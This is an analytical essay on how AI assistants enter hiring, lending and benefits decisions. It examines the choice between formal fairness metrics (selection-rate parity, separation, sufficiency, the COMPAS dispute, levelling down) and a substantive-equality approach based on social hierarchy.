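# Substantive equality and the choice of harm metrics for AI assistants in hiring, lending and benefits decisions

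## How AI assistants enter these decisions, and what a harm metric is

An AI assistant is a general-purpose language model product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that can read documents, answer questions, score or recommend options, and act on a user's behalf. Employers use assistants to sort job applicants, lenders use them to process loan paperwork, and public agencies use them to handle claims for food aid or unemployment benefits. These decisions allocate benefits and burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes algorithms that do this from those that supply information or carry out a task, such as translation, and notes that writing on fairness has focused most on allocation.

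A harm metric is a number that an evaluator uses to judge whether, and how badly, a system hurts the people it affects. There are many such metrics, and the same system can look fair on one and unfair on another. The choice between them depends partly on statistics and partly on a much older disagreement about whether equality requires only treating similar people similarly when a decision is made, or also considering what the decision does to groups that a society already ranks low.

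### From file to decision

Suppose a logistics company advertises a job and 400 people send a CV. A recruiter can ask an AI assistant to summarize each CV in a paragraph, score it against the job description, rank all 400 and recommend twenty applicants for interview. If the assistant has access to the company's email, it can also send the invitations and rejections. The recruiter formally makes every decision, but whether she does in practice depends on how far down the list she reads. If she stops at the twentieth name, the other 380 applicants are rejected on the basis of the assistant's ranking, without anyone having read their CVs.

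Much of the survey evidence on hiring comes from companies that sell help with résumés, so it deserves some caution. Resume Genius (2026) surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and reported that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment, most often to screen résumés (58%). MyPerfectResume, another such company, polled 1,000 US human resources employees for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), and 73% said they use AI in hiring decisions. In the same poll, 65% said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them, according to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many applicants the software rejects, and "AI" can mean an old keyword filter as well as a language model.

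Official and university figures cover only parts of the labour market. Half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers' profiles to vacancies, according to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 71% of financial firms already advanced in AI are using or piloting it in human resources, compared with 36% of other financial firms. Human resources includes many tasks besides recruitment.

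Loan applications are handled differently, because lenders used statistical scoring long before they had AI assistants. Say a plumber wants a loan to buy a van, and uploads bank statements, tax returns and a form. A credit-scoring model fitted to the bank's past loans estimates the chance that she will repay. Before that estimate, the assistant can extract income figures from the documents and summarise the file for the loan officer. Afterwards, it may draft the letter that explains a refusal. If the summary leaves out the reason for a missed payment, it can change the officer's decision without changing the score.

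In mid-2025, none of the 13 banks that European Central Bank supervisors met for *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) used generative AI, such as an assistant, to produce credit scores. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Ten of the banks used other kinds of AI for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models were mainly based on decision trees, a well-established technique, and warns against generalising from so small a sample. The banks' reasons for not using generative AI could also quickly stop applying as models get cheaper and better.

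Language models have spread further elsewhere in the bank. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI, and listed document analysis and customer support among the areas where they are adopting generative AI. The European Banking Authority found that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. The most common uses in the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) are fraud alerts, help for call-centre staff and self-service guidance. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that 71% of financial firms are adopting generative AI and that 54% are at least piloting some form of AI in credit risk and underwriting. The 71% figure does not imply that the AI used in credit is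 generative, because a firm may use a language model for its emails and a decision tree for its loans.

A person usually makes the final lending decision, except on small retail loans, which banks in the ECB's sample often automated. But the banks meant different things by a "human in the loop", and at some of them the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

People may use an AI assistant before they apply for benefits. A parent might ask a chatbot whether she qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid scheme, and a wrong answer could stop her from applying. Some states already run such chatbots for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). New Hampshire officials are working with Google Gemini on how applicants submit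 information at the start of an unemployment claim. Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, describes a Maryland agent, built in partnership with Anthropic, that helps residents through the application process. Pennsylvania uses an AI tool to check that scanned documents are legible after applicants submit them.

Michigan's "case reader" for SNAP applications operates closest to the decision itself. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), it runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for building generative AI and other machine learning applications. Because the platform supports both, its use doesn't show how much of the reading a language model does. The agency says all applications are subject to review to determine eligibility. Florida's legislators included an AI system to check SNAP eligibility in the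 state's 2027 budget. The pressure to automate will probably grow. Axios reports that SNAP and Medicaid will introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, and that states are giving some of the extra work to AI.

These uses are not widespread. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) finds that most US states are still early in adopting AI. AOC's *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases* reports that generative AI was still rare among the more than 200 government uses the OECD reviewed in 2025. The people closest to the work also have reservations. APHSA (2025), the association of US state and local human services agencies, ran focus groups on chatbots that answer questions about SNAP cases. Participants thought the chatbots could help with very straightforward cases but lacked confidence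 in them for complicated ones.

In Catalonia, municipalities must decide whether a household that has stopped paying its energy bills qualifies for continued supply. A civil servant uploads the household's details, and an older kind of automated system, which follows fixed rules, collects the income data, checks eligibility and fills in the report. The OECD stresses that such a system always returns the same result for the same inputs. A language model, by contrast, may score the same file differently on two occasions, or when a user rewords the request, so an evaluator has to run each file several times before treating a difference between two applicants' scores as meaningful.

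### Developers, deployers and misuse

The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its terms of use. The deployer is the employer, lender or agency that uses the assistant in decisions about people. The person being decided about may never use the assistant herself. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call people in her position indirect stakeholders, and give the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with a language model. A dissatisfied user can complain or switch products, but a rejected applicant may not know that an assistant was used.

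Many deployers can use the same developer's model. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal workflows on outside models, and 76% used models from OpenAI. Machado observes that generative AI systems often come from a few large providers and use models that are not fully transparent to the banks. A fault in one model may therefore recur in thousands of offices, where staff see only their own files and cannot inspect the model.

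There is no agreement on who should be responsible for the result. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators would put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often wanted to decide case by case.

A developer evaluating its model for discrimination can look for two different things. One is misuse, where a user asks the model to discriminate. A landlord's agent might tell it to drop every applicant with a foreign surname, or a manager might ask for a pretext to refuse women of childbearing age. The wrong is visible in the request, so the evaluator can write a few hundred such requests and count how often the model complies.

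The second kind of harm comes from ordinary use. The recruiter with 400 CVs asks for the best twenty, and nobody mentions sex, race or religion. The assistant makes the selection, and women fare worse than men. The request gives the model nothing to refuse, and no single conversation looks wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares groups across many files. A model could therefore refuse every discriminatory instruction and still cause this kind of harm. Most of the dispute over harm metrics concerns ordinary use, because evaluators have to decide what counts as harm there before they can measure it.

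### What the numbers count

A protected group is defined by a trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination in the relevant setting. Two quantities recur in almost every metric. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the decision-maker is trying to predict, such as repaying a loan.

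In an invented example, a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applications from group A and 200 of 500 from group B, so the selection rates are 60% and 40%. The lender also knows the base rates, which are the shares of applicants who would repay: 80% in A and 70% in B. Evaluators cannot determine by arithmetic whether the ten-point gap in repayment excuses all, half or none of the twenty-point gap in approval. The cause of the repayment gap also matters. If B's members repay less often because employers have long paid them less, one evaluator will treat the base rate simply as a fact about risk, and another will treat it as part of the harm.

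The lender would not know the base rates, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An employer likewise never learns how the candidates it rejected would have performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes algorithms that predict a future event from those that report a present fact. Eligibility for benefits is mostly a present fact, so a careful caseworker can reopen the file and establish whether the family qualified. An evaluator can therefore count wrongful refusals of benefits in each group with a confidence that is seldom possible in hiring or lending.

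Selection rates are also limited because they usually cover only the people who applied. The OECD cites an estimate that, before Catalonia automated its energy reports, more than half of eligible households missed out on support because of the procedure and paperwork. An agency could approve every claim it received from a group and still leave most of that group's eligible members without support.

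Statisticians have built many metrics from these components. Some compare selection rates between groups, as the US four-fifths rule does. Others require equal error rates across groups (separation) or require that a given score mean the same thing in every group (sufficiency). The philosopher Brian Hedden surveyed eleven such measures in 2021.

How good a metric needs to be depends on how the evaluator will use the result. A developer comparing two versions of a model can use a crude measure if its errors affect both versions equally. To block a release, the developer needs a well-justified threshold, because a false alarm is expensive and a missed harm reaches every deployer at once. Metrics can also inform the terms of use. If a model treats groups unevenly on loan files, the developer might forbid fully automated lending decisions but allow summaries. A regulator who uses a metric only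 to choose where to start an investigation can tolerate many false alarms, since investigators will then examine the files.

### Two principles of equality

Formal equality is the principle that decision-makers should treat people the same when they are alike in the relevant respects. An evaluator using this principle compares applicants with the same qualifications, or the same chance of repaying a loan, and objects if group membership changes the result.

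Substantive equality, as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon defines it, depends on whether a practice maintains or reduces social hierarchy, a lasting ranking of groups that affects their material conditions and dignity. An evaluator using this definition may fault an assistant that treats every file alike if the decisions help keep a low-ranked group in that position.

Formal equality has a practical advantage because two evaluators with the same decisions and group labels will compute the same selection rates, even if they disagree about politics. To measure substantive equality, they must first decide which groups have low standing in a given society and which losses help keep them there, and two honest evaluators could decide differently. Formal metrics also depend on prior choices, since someone has to pick the groups and decide which characteristics are relevant. Can substantive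 equality guide the choice of harm metric and still yield numbers that evaluators working separately on the same assistant would reproduce?

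## The case for formal fairness metrics

Formal metrics already produce numbers that separate evaluators can reproduce, which their defenders consider very important when an employer, a rejected applicant and a judge disagree about the same files. The metrics are also symmetric, meaning that the formula stays the same if an evaluator swaps the labels of two groups. A man who fares worse than comparable women therefore has the same complaint as a woman in the reverse position, and a developer with customers in a hundred countries doesn't have to decide which groups have low social status in each one.

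Defenders add that the necessary data is often available and that the metrics stay close to anti-discrimination law. Both claims are truer of some metrics than of others.

### Changing one detail in a file

Discrimination is hard to prove when people make the decisions. Managers who discriminate may lie about it, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that they may not know they are doing it. The paper cites eye-tracking research in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on a CV, most of it on six items such as the applicant's name and current job. Nobody can reconstruct how a manager weighed those items, and she may have made up her own explanation afterwards. By contrast, an evaluator with access to a screening algorithm can rerun it to find out whether a rejected candidate would have received an offer if one characteristic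 had been different, and she can do this for a whole population of candidates.

In a paired test, an evaluator copies a file, changes only a sign of group membership, and compares the results. Researchers ran such tests on human employers long before AI assistants existed. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, CVs with typically African-American names were much less likely to receive a callback than similar CVs with common white names. With an assistant, an evaluator can run thousands of pairs and repeat each one to average out random variation in the scores. She needs no data on how the applicants would have performed in the job.

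A test that changes details in an application measures only the effect of those details. If an evaluator replaces "Emily" with "James" and leaves a five-year career break in the file, she learns how the name affects the assistant's response, but not how the assistant's treatment of career breaks affects women. An algorithm with no access to race or sex can still rely on something that correlates with them.

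Kleinberg and colleagues want investigators to examine how an algorithm was built as well as its outputs. In their account, a "trainer" learns from data on past workers and produces a "screener", which scores new applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the predictors to consider and the training procedure, and the screener follows mechanically from those choices. Suppose a data-entry firm trains its algorithm to predict hours at work instead of the amount of data entered. Women with more childcare duties may then score lower, and an investigator can trace the gap to the firm's choice of outcome. She may also find that a gap reflects differences that existed between the groups before anyone applied.

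This part of the argument applies poorly to AI assistants. A recruiter who asks for "the best twenty" hasn't specified an outcome that anyone could inspect, and the developer trained the model on a vast range of text, not on the recruiter's past hires. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their framework to cases where the algorithms and training data are fixed, stored and open to inspection, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. An outsider testing an assistant usually has only the prompt and the output, which are enough for a paired test but not for tracing a disparity to its source in the training data.

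The connection with law is clearest in the United States. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and a paired test can provide direct evidence of it. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification, and a claim usually starts from a comparison of selection rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) as an example. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which left far fewer black employees eligible. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive. The same disparity would have been lawful if the job had really required a diploma.

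A gap in selection rates opens a legal inquiry but does not settle it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can help with the next step. An employer can calculate how much predicted performance it would lose by reducing the gap, and a court can then judge whether the business reason is genuine. They also note two rationales for the disparate-impact standard, whose constitutionality is disputed. Some scholars see it as a way to expose hidden motives, and others as a way to end the subordination of certain groups. Supporters of formal equality and supporters of substantive equality can therefore both have a use for the selection-rate gap.

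### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and in group B, 600 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not. The table also shows the results for a perfect predictor, which would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else.

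| | Model, group A | Model, group B | Perfect predictor, group A | Perfect predictor, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 620 | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 540 | 800 | 600 |
| Share of non-repayers approved | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of repayers refused | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 94.7% | 87.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of refused who would repay | 33.3% | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |

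Selection-rate parity holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. The model's rates are 76% and 62%, so it fails this test. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, is more lenient and flags a group's selection rate only if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The model passes because 62% is about 82% of 76%.

The model passes narrowly and would have failed if it had approved 13 fewer people from B. The result also depends on counting approvals rather than refusals, since applicants from B are 58% more likely than applicants from A to be refused (380 against 240). The rule also gives erratic results in small samples. An employer that hires four of five men and three of five women has a ratio of 0.75, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

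Separation holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are equal across groups. In this example, the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would not repay whom the model approves, and the false negative rate is the share of applicants who would repay whom it refuses. Both rates are equal across groups here, so separation holds. An applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of getting a loan whichever group she belongs to.

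Sufficiency holds when the same score or decision implies the same chance of the outcome in every group. It fails here because approved applicants from B would default more than twice as often as those from A (12.9% against 5.3%). Among refused applicants, a third of those from A would have repaid, compared with less than a sixth of those from B.

An evaluator can compute selection rates from decisions and group labels alone. Separation and sufficiency also require outcomes, and a lender sees outcomes only for the people it approves. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and show how badly it can distort the data. If a manager feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interview poorly, the firm's records will understate how well women perform compared with men who have similar CVs, and an algorithm trained on those records will reproduce the error.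 The claim that formal metrics need only data the evaluator already has is therefore true of paired tests and selection rates, partly true of sufficiency, and mostly false of separation outside fields such as benefits.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between separation and sufficiency became well known through COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe and used in criminal courts to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe and several academics replied that a high-risk rating implied a similar chance of reoffending for both groups. *Escaping the Impossibility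 of Fairness* (Green, 2022) explains that ProPublica had found a violation of separation, while Northpointe was defending the tool by appealing to sufficiency.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that no adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both sides. Her proof uses an identity that links four quantities in any group. A "positive" is a high-risk rating in her setting and an approval in lending, but the algebra is the same.

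Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that would repay. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who would repay, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N applicants, pN would repay, and the model approves pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N would not repay, and the model approves (1 − p)N × FPR of them. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of approved non-repayers to approved repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

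(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, every term on the right-hand side is equal except p/(1 − p), the odds of repayment, which are 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The false positive rates must therefore differ. To raise B's PPV from 87.1% to 94.7% without refusing more of B's repayers, the lender would have to approve only 7.5% of B's non-repayers, while still approving 20% of A's. It would then approve 570 people from B, and the selection-rate ratio would fall to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

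In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as measured by arrests. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, this difference in measured rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which raised the ratio further.

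There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the odds are equal and the conflict disappears. It also disappears with perfect prediction, because 1 − PPV is then zero and so is FPR, whatever the base rate. (A lender could also bring 1 − PPV to zero by approving only applicants who were certain to repay. But if it refused some repayers in each group at the same rate, they would make up a larger share of the refused in A than in B, and sufficiency would fail there.)

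In the lending example, a lender with perfect predictions would satisfy separation and sufficiency but fail the four-fifths rule, because 600 divided by 800 is 0.75. A lender making 260 mistakes passes the same rule. To pass, the lender with perfect predictions would have to approve 40 people from B who will default, or refuse 50 people from A who will repay.

### Living with the conflict

The impossibility result is a fact about prediction, so it applies to human decision-makers as well as software. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the researchers who proved a closely related theorem, stresses this point and that the result applies to employment, housing and financial services as well as criminal justice. The survey recommends using metrics as diagnostic tools, but warns that if evaluators run all of them, almost every system will look faulty on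 at least one.

Some researchers try to avoid this conflict by letting a model defer cases to a person. A bank could let the model decide only a set of files in which both groups have the same base rate, and give the rest to its staff. Separation and sufficiency could then both hold for the model's decisions. But the staff would still face the conflict in the files they received, and so would anyone who assessed the bank's decisions as a whole.

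Philosophers disagree about which measure to keep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden surveyed eleven measures and concluded that only calibration within groups, a form of sufficiency, is necessary for fairness. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 70% in each group have the predicted outcome. Without it, he argues, the same score would be different evidence for people in different groups. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for all of them.

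Two other philosophers, Babic and Johnson King, compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. They treat a difference as preliminary evidence that the decision-maker does not care equally about the groups. The lender's model makes 40 false positives and 80 false negatives in group A, and 80 false positives and 60 false negatives in group B. The ratios differ, so the model is suspect by their measure, even though it satisfies separation exactly.

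The choice of fairness metric for an AI assistant should depend on which mistake does the damage. A family wrongly refused food aid suffers nearly all the harm from that error, so an evaluator of a benefits system has good reason to compare false negative rates. A loan officer who relies on a score needs it to mean the same thing for every applicant, so an evaluator of a lending system has reason to check sufficiency. Neither evaluator has to claim that the metric captures all of fairness.

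### The same standard for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend formal equality but reject most of the formal metrics as rules for designing a system. They would have a lender estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on one that isn't. If r is the applicant's chance of repaying, the loan is worth making when 1,000r is greater than 3,000(1 − r), or when r is above 75%. The lender approves everyone above that threshold and nobody below it, regardless of group.

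Error rates can still differ between groups under this rule. Suppose two new groups, C and D, each have 200 applicants. In C, 100 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 100 have a 50% chance. In D, 100 have an 80% chance and 100 have a 50% chance. The lender knows these chances exactly and approves the better half of each group. About 9% of the applicants in C who would not repay receive loans, compared with about 29% in D. Among approved applicants, 95% in C will repay, compared with 80% in D. Separation therefore fails, and so does sufficiency when measured on the decisions alone, even though the underlying scores are perfectly calibrated.

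Unequal error rates may result from a double standard or from different distributions of risk in the two groups. The fairness of a threshold concerns people near it, but a group's error rates also depend on people far above and below it. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

A later paper under the same title, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), shows what can go wrong when a designer forces the rates to match. It uses survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate their risk of diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. They could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would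 get an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person satisfies selection-rate parity or equalises false positive rates.

This is a powerful argument against imposing parity where the risk estimates are good and each decision mainly affects the person concerned. It is weaker in lending and hiring. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that data can misstate risk, and that a lender could have reason to vary its threshold by group if this would spread wealth more evenly over time. Using a threshold also doesn't show that the estimates behind it were made honestly. They give the example of a bank that wants to lend less to minority applicants, so it scores people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood,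 the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by area.

An AI assistant could produce the same effect without anyone intending it, for instance by leaving individual details out of its summaries of some files. An evaluator who checks sufficiency should therefore also check whether the system ignored information that would have made its estimates more accurate.

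Accuracy can also conflict with the paired test. COMPAS does not adjust its scores for sex, and in Broward County fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. The tool overstated women's risk, which a check of sufficiency by sex detects. A designer could correct this by letting the algorithm use sex, but it would then fail a paired test because it would give different scores to two files that differed only in sex. In hiring, US law forbids that kind of adjustment even when the statistics behind it are sound. Choosing between these metrics requires deciding whether equal treatment means ignoring a trait or estimating risk accurately for the people who have it.

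### Levelling down

Designers who target parity can reach it by making people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. In the lending example, a lender using the perfect predictor can pass the four-fifths rule by refusing loans to 50 people from A who would have repaid. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although nobody in B gains a loan.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that the field routinely closes gaps between groups by making some people worse off, mostly without noticing. Designers usually ask software for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity constraint. Reversing the decisions about which the model is least confident closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because many of those decisions would have been wrong anyway. The software therefore approves more people in the group that is behind and refuses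 more people in the group that is ahead. When they ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard example data, both did this. They also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods improved equality by reducing the average detection rate for every group.

Standard reports don't show these losses because they give only the difference between groups. An evaluator who learns that a gap in approval rates has fallen from 14 points to 4 can't tell whether B's rate rose ten points, A's fell ten, or both fell. Publishing each group's rate next to the gap would solve this with almost no extra work.

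The objection to levelling down is strongest where one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of cancer screening, where missing more tumours in white patients does nothing for Black patients. Benefits decisions are often similar, since wrongly refusing an eligible family does not help another family qualify. Hiring is different because places are limited. If a recruiter can interview only twenty people, turning one applicant away lets another be interviewed. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified to remove an entrenched advantage or to force reform. For example, officials in Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause.

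The objection applies to how designers enforce parity, so the metrics are still usable as warnings. For enforcement, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. A designer sets a floor that every group must reach, such as a minimum selection rate or a minimum share of qualified people accepted, and then looks for the most accurate model that meets it. Making a better-off group worse off doesn't help the model reach the floor. They tested this on a standard dataset for predicting income. As they raised the minimum selection rate, the lower group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Enforcing parity on the same data reduced the higher group's rate.

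The constraint reduced accuracy, and in lending that can hurt the people it is supposed to help. A lender can meet a minimum approval rate for group B by approving people who will default, and borrowers who default face fees, penalties and more trouble getting credit later. Setting a minimum approval rate for repayers instead avoids this. In the lending example, the model already approves 90% of repayers in both groups, so it would meet a minimum of 85% without any change.

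A floor of this kind keeps the symmetry of formal metrics, because it is the same for every group, but it no longer requires groups to come out equal. Someone still has to choose its level, and no formula supplies one. The floor also takes the base rates as given. Evaluators could check that the lender approves 90% of repayers in both groups without asking why 800 people in A would repay and only 600 in B. Green blames this narrow focus on the moment of decision for the failures of formal metrics.

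## The case for judging systems by their effect on social hierarchy

Supporters of substantive equality argue that formal metrics don't account for why base rates differ between groups. If people in one group are less likely to repay a loan because their pay is low, a lender that predicts repayment accurately will refuse them more often, so low pay will also reduce their access to credit. An evaluator who compares only people with the same chance of repaying will find nothing wrong.

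### How equal treatment can preserve inequality

*Substantive Equality* (MacKinnon, 2011) traces formal equality to Aristotle's rule of treating likes alike and unlikes unalike. The rule doesn't specify who is like whom, so judges take the answer from society as they find it. If a society has made two groups unlike in a way that matters to a decision, treating them differently looks rational. MacKinnon concludes that the worse an inequality gets, the less formal equality can do about it.

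She illustrates this with US Supreme Court cases. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the Court struck down Idaho's sex-based rules on who should administer the estate of someone who died without a will. She argues that it could do so because judges could presume that women knew something about business. If society had kept all women illiterate, women would have needed the ruling more, but the Court would have upheld the rules as rational. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the Court rejected a rule under which the armed forces paid benefits automatically to servicemen's wives but made servicewomen's husbands prove that they were dependants. The rule would have been easier to defend if nearly every military spouse had been a dependent wife.

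Predictions can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the lending example, employers stop hiring people from group B, and the number of B's 1,000 applicants who would repay falls from 600 to 400. A lender with perfect predictions would then refuse 600 applicants from B instead of 400, and it would still satisfy separation and sufficiency even though the inequality had grown.

The parallel isn't exact, because the rules in MacKinnon's cases judged all women by a generalisation about women, while a good credit model estimates each applicant's own chance of repaying. A member of B with a high income still gets her loan. MacKinnon also accepts that formal equality works well where the supposed difference between groups is an illusion. If an assistant scores the same CV lower under a woman's name, a paired test detects this without a theory of hierarchy. Her criticism concerns groups that actually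 differ because of how society has treated them.

In her essay *Equality*, MacKinnon (2020) argues that people who want equal treatment have to resemble whoever is at the top of the existing hierarchy. Men and women differ from each other equally, yet the law usually takes men as the standard. For example, an employer who wants an unbroken career history has in mind a worker who has someone else to look after their children.

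### Inequality as a ranking

MacKinnon defines inequality as a social relation of ranking, usually between groups, that exists before any law or official decision. The ranking itself makes the groups unequal, and low pay, violence and contempt are its signs and consequences. The losses are nearly always material as well as dignitary. She criticises courts that treat injured dignity as the whole test, because they can then overlook the material losses.

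Applying this definition means first working out what the particular inequality consists of, which differs from one hierarchy to another, and then asking whether the facts at hand are an instance of it. For sex, MacKinnon points to sexual violence and to the economy, where jobs that mainly women do pay less than jobs that mainly men do.

Suppose an employer asks an assistant to suggest wages. It proposes $22 an hour for care coordinators, who are mostly women, and $29 for warehouse supervisors, who are mostly men, although the jobs demand similar skill and responsibility. A paired test that changes a candidate's sex would show no difference, because the assistant would offer a male care coordinator $22 as well. Under MacKinnon's test, the pay gap between the two jobs is still sex inequality. She notes that US courts don't recognise such claims.

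The definition covers only real social groups, such as African Americans or disabled people, and not categories that someone invents for a purpose, such as everyone who can't lift more than 30 pounds. MacKinnon adds that a hierarchy must be systemic, cumulative, structural and vertical, and that courts can assess the concrete evidence for one. A manager's authority over a clerk doesn't count as a hierarchy in this sense. Green distinguishes caste-like arrangements from lines of authority that help an organisation work, provided that the people in charge are accountable to those below them.

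MacKinnon considers equality a fact before it is a value. In her view, no group is inferior to another, so a practice that ranks groups rests on a falsehood. A sceptic could reply that equal worth is a moral claim that no court could discover from evidence. An evaluator can leave that dispute open, because she only needs to establish whether a society treats one group as lower than another, which is at least partly a matter of observation.

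### *Andrews*, Fiss and the law

MacKinnon dates substantive equality in law to *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1989. British Columbia allowed only citizens to enter the legal profession. According to a Government of Canada background paper, the province's Court of Appeal had applied a formal test, under which people in similar situations were entitled to similar treatment. The Supreme Court reached the same result but rejected that reasoning and focused on how the law affected the people concerned. LEAF, a feminist legal organisation, reports in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia (1989)* that it argued for substantive equality before the Court and had a major influence on the Court's interpretation.

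In *Andrews v British Columbia*, Justice McIntyre defined discrimination by its effect, "whether intentional or not". He also wrote that "identical treatment may frequently produce serious inequality", a passage that Alexi's *The Concept of Equal Treatment* quotes. MacKinnon approves of the lack of an intent requirement because most inequality isn't intentional. On her reading, a Canadian court first has to decide whether the inequality in a case is part of an inequality that already exists in society.

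*Andrews* is better evidence that a court can reason this way than that doing so changes results, because the citizenship rule failed under both approaches. The new approach also took time to become settled. MacKinnon herself thinks the Canadian court mistakenly turned to more abstract tests for a time before it openly returned to *Andrews* in 2008.

An older American form of the idea is the "group disadvantaging principle", which the legal scholar Owen Fiss proposed in his 1976 article *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. As *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* explains, courts following it would interpret the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as a ban on laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups. Lawyers now call this an antisubordination principle. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, contrasts it with an anticlassification principle,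 which is concerned with individuals and would have the state ignore race. Segregated schools violated both principles, since they sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. The principles conflict over affirmative action, which takes account of race to improve a group's position.

Fiss's principle did not prevail in constitutional law. *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* recounts that in *Washington v. Davis*, also from 1976, the Supreme Court made a racially discriminatory purpose the core of an equal protection violation, so a disproportionate effect was not enough.

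In *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* (2018), Fiss attributes the continued subjugation of a group to policies in every area of life, including schooling, jobs, housing and public services. For example, a woman whom an AI assistant screens out of a job has less income to show a lender, and she may then need benefits. An evaluator who tests hiring, lending and benefits assistants separately may find three modest disparities and miss that the same people bear all of them.

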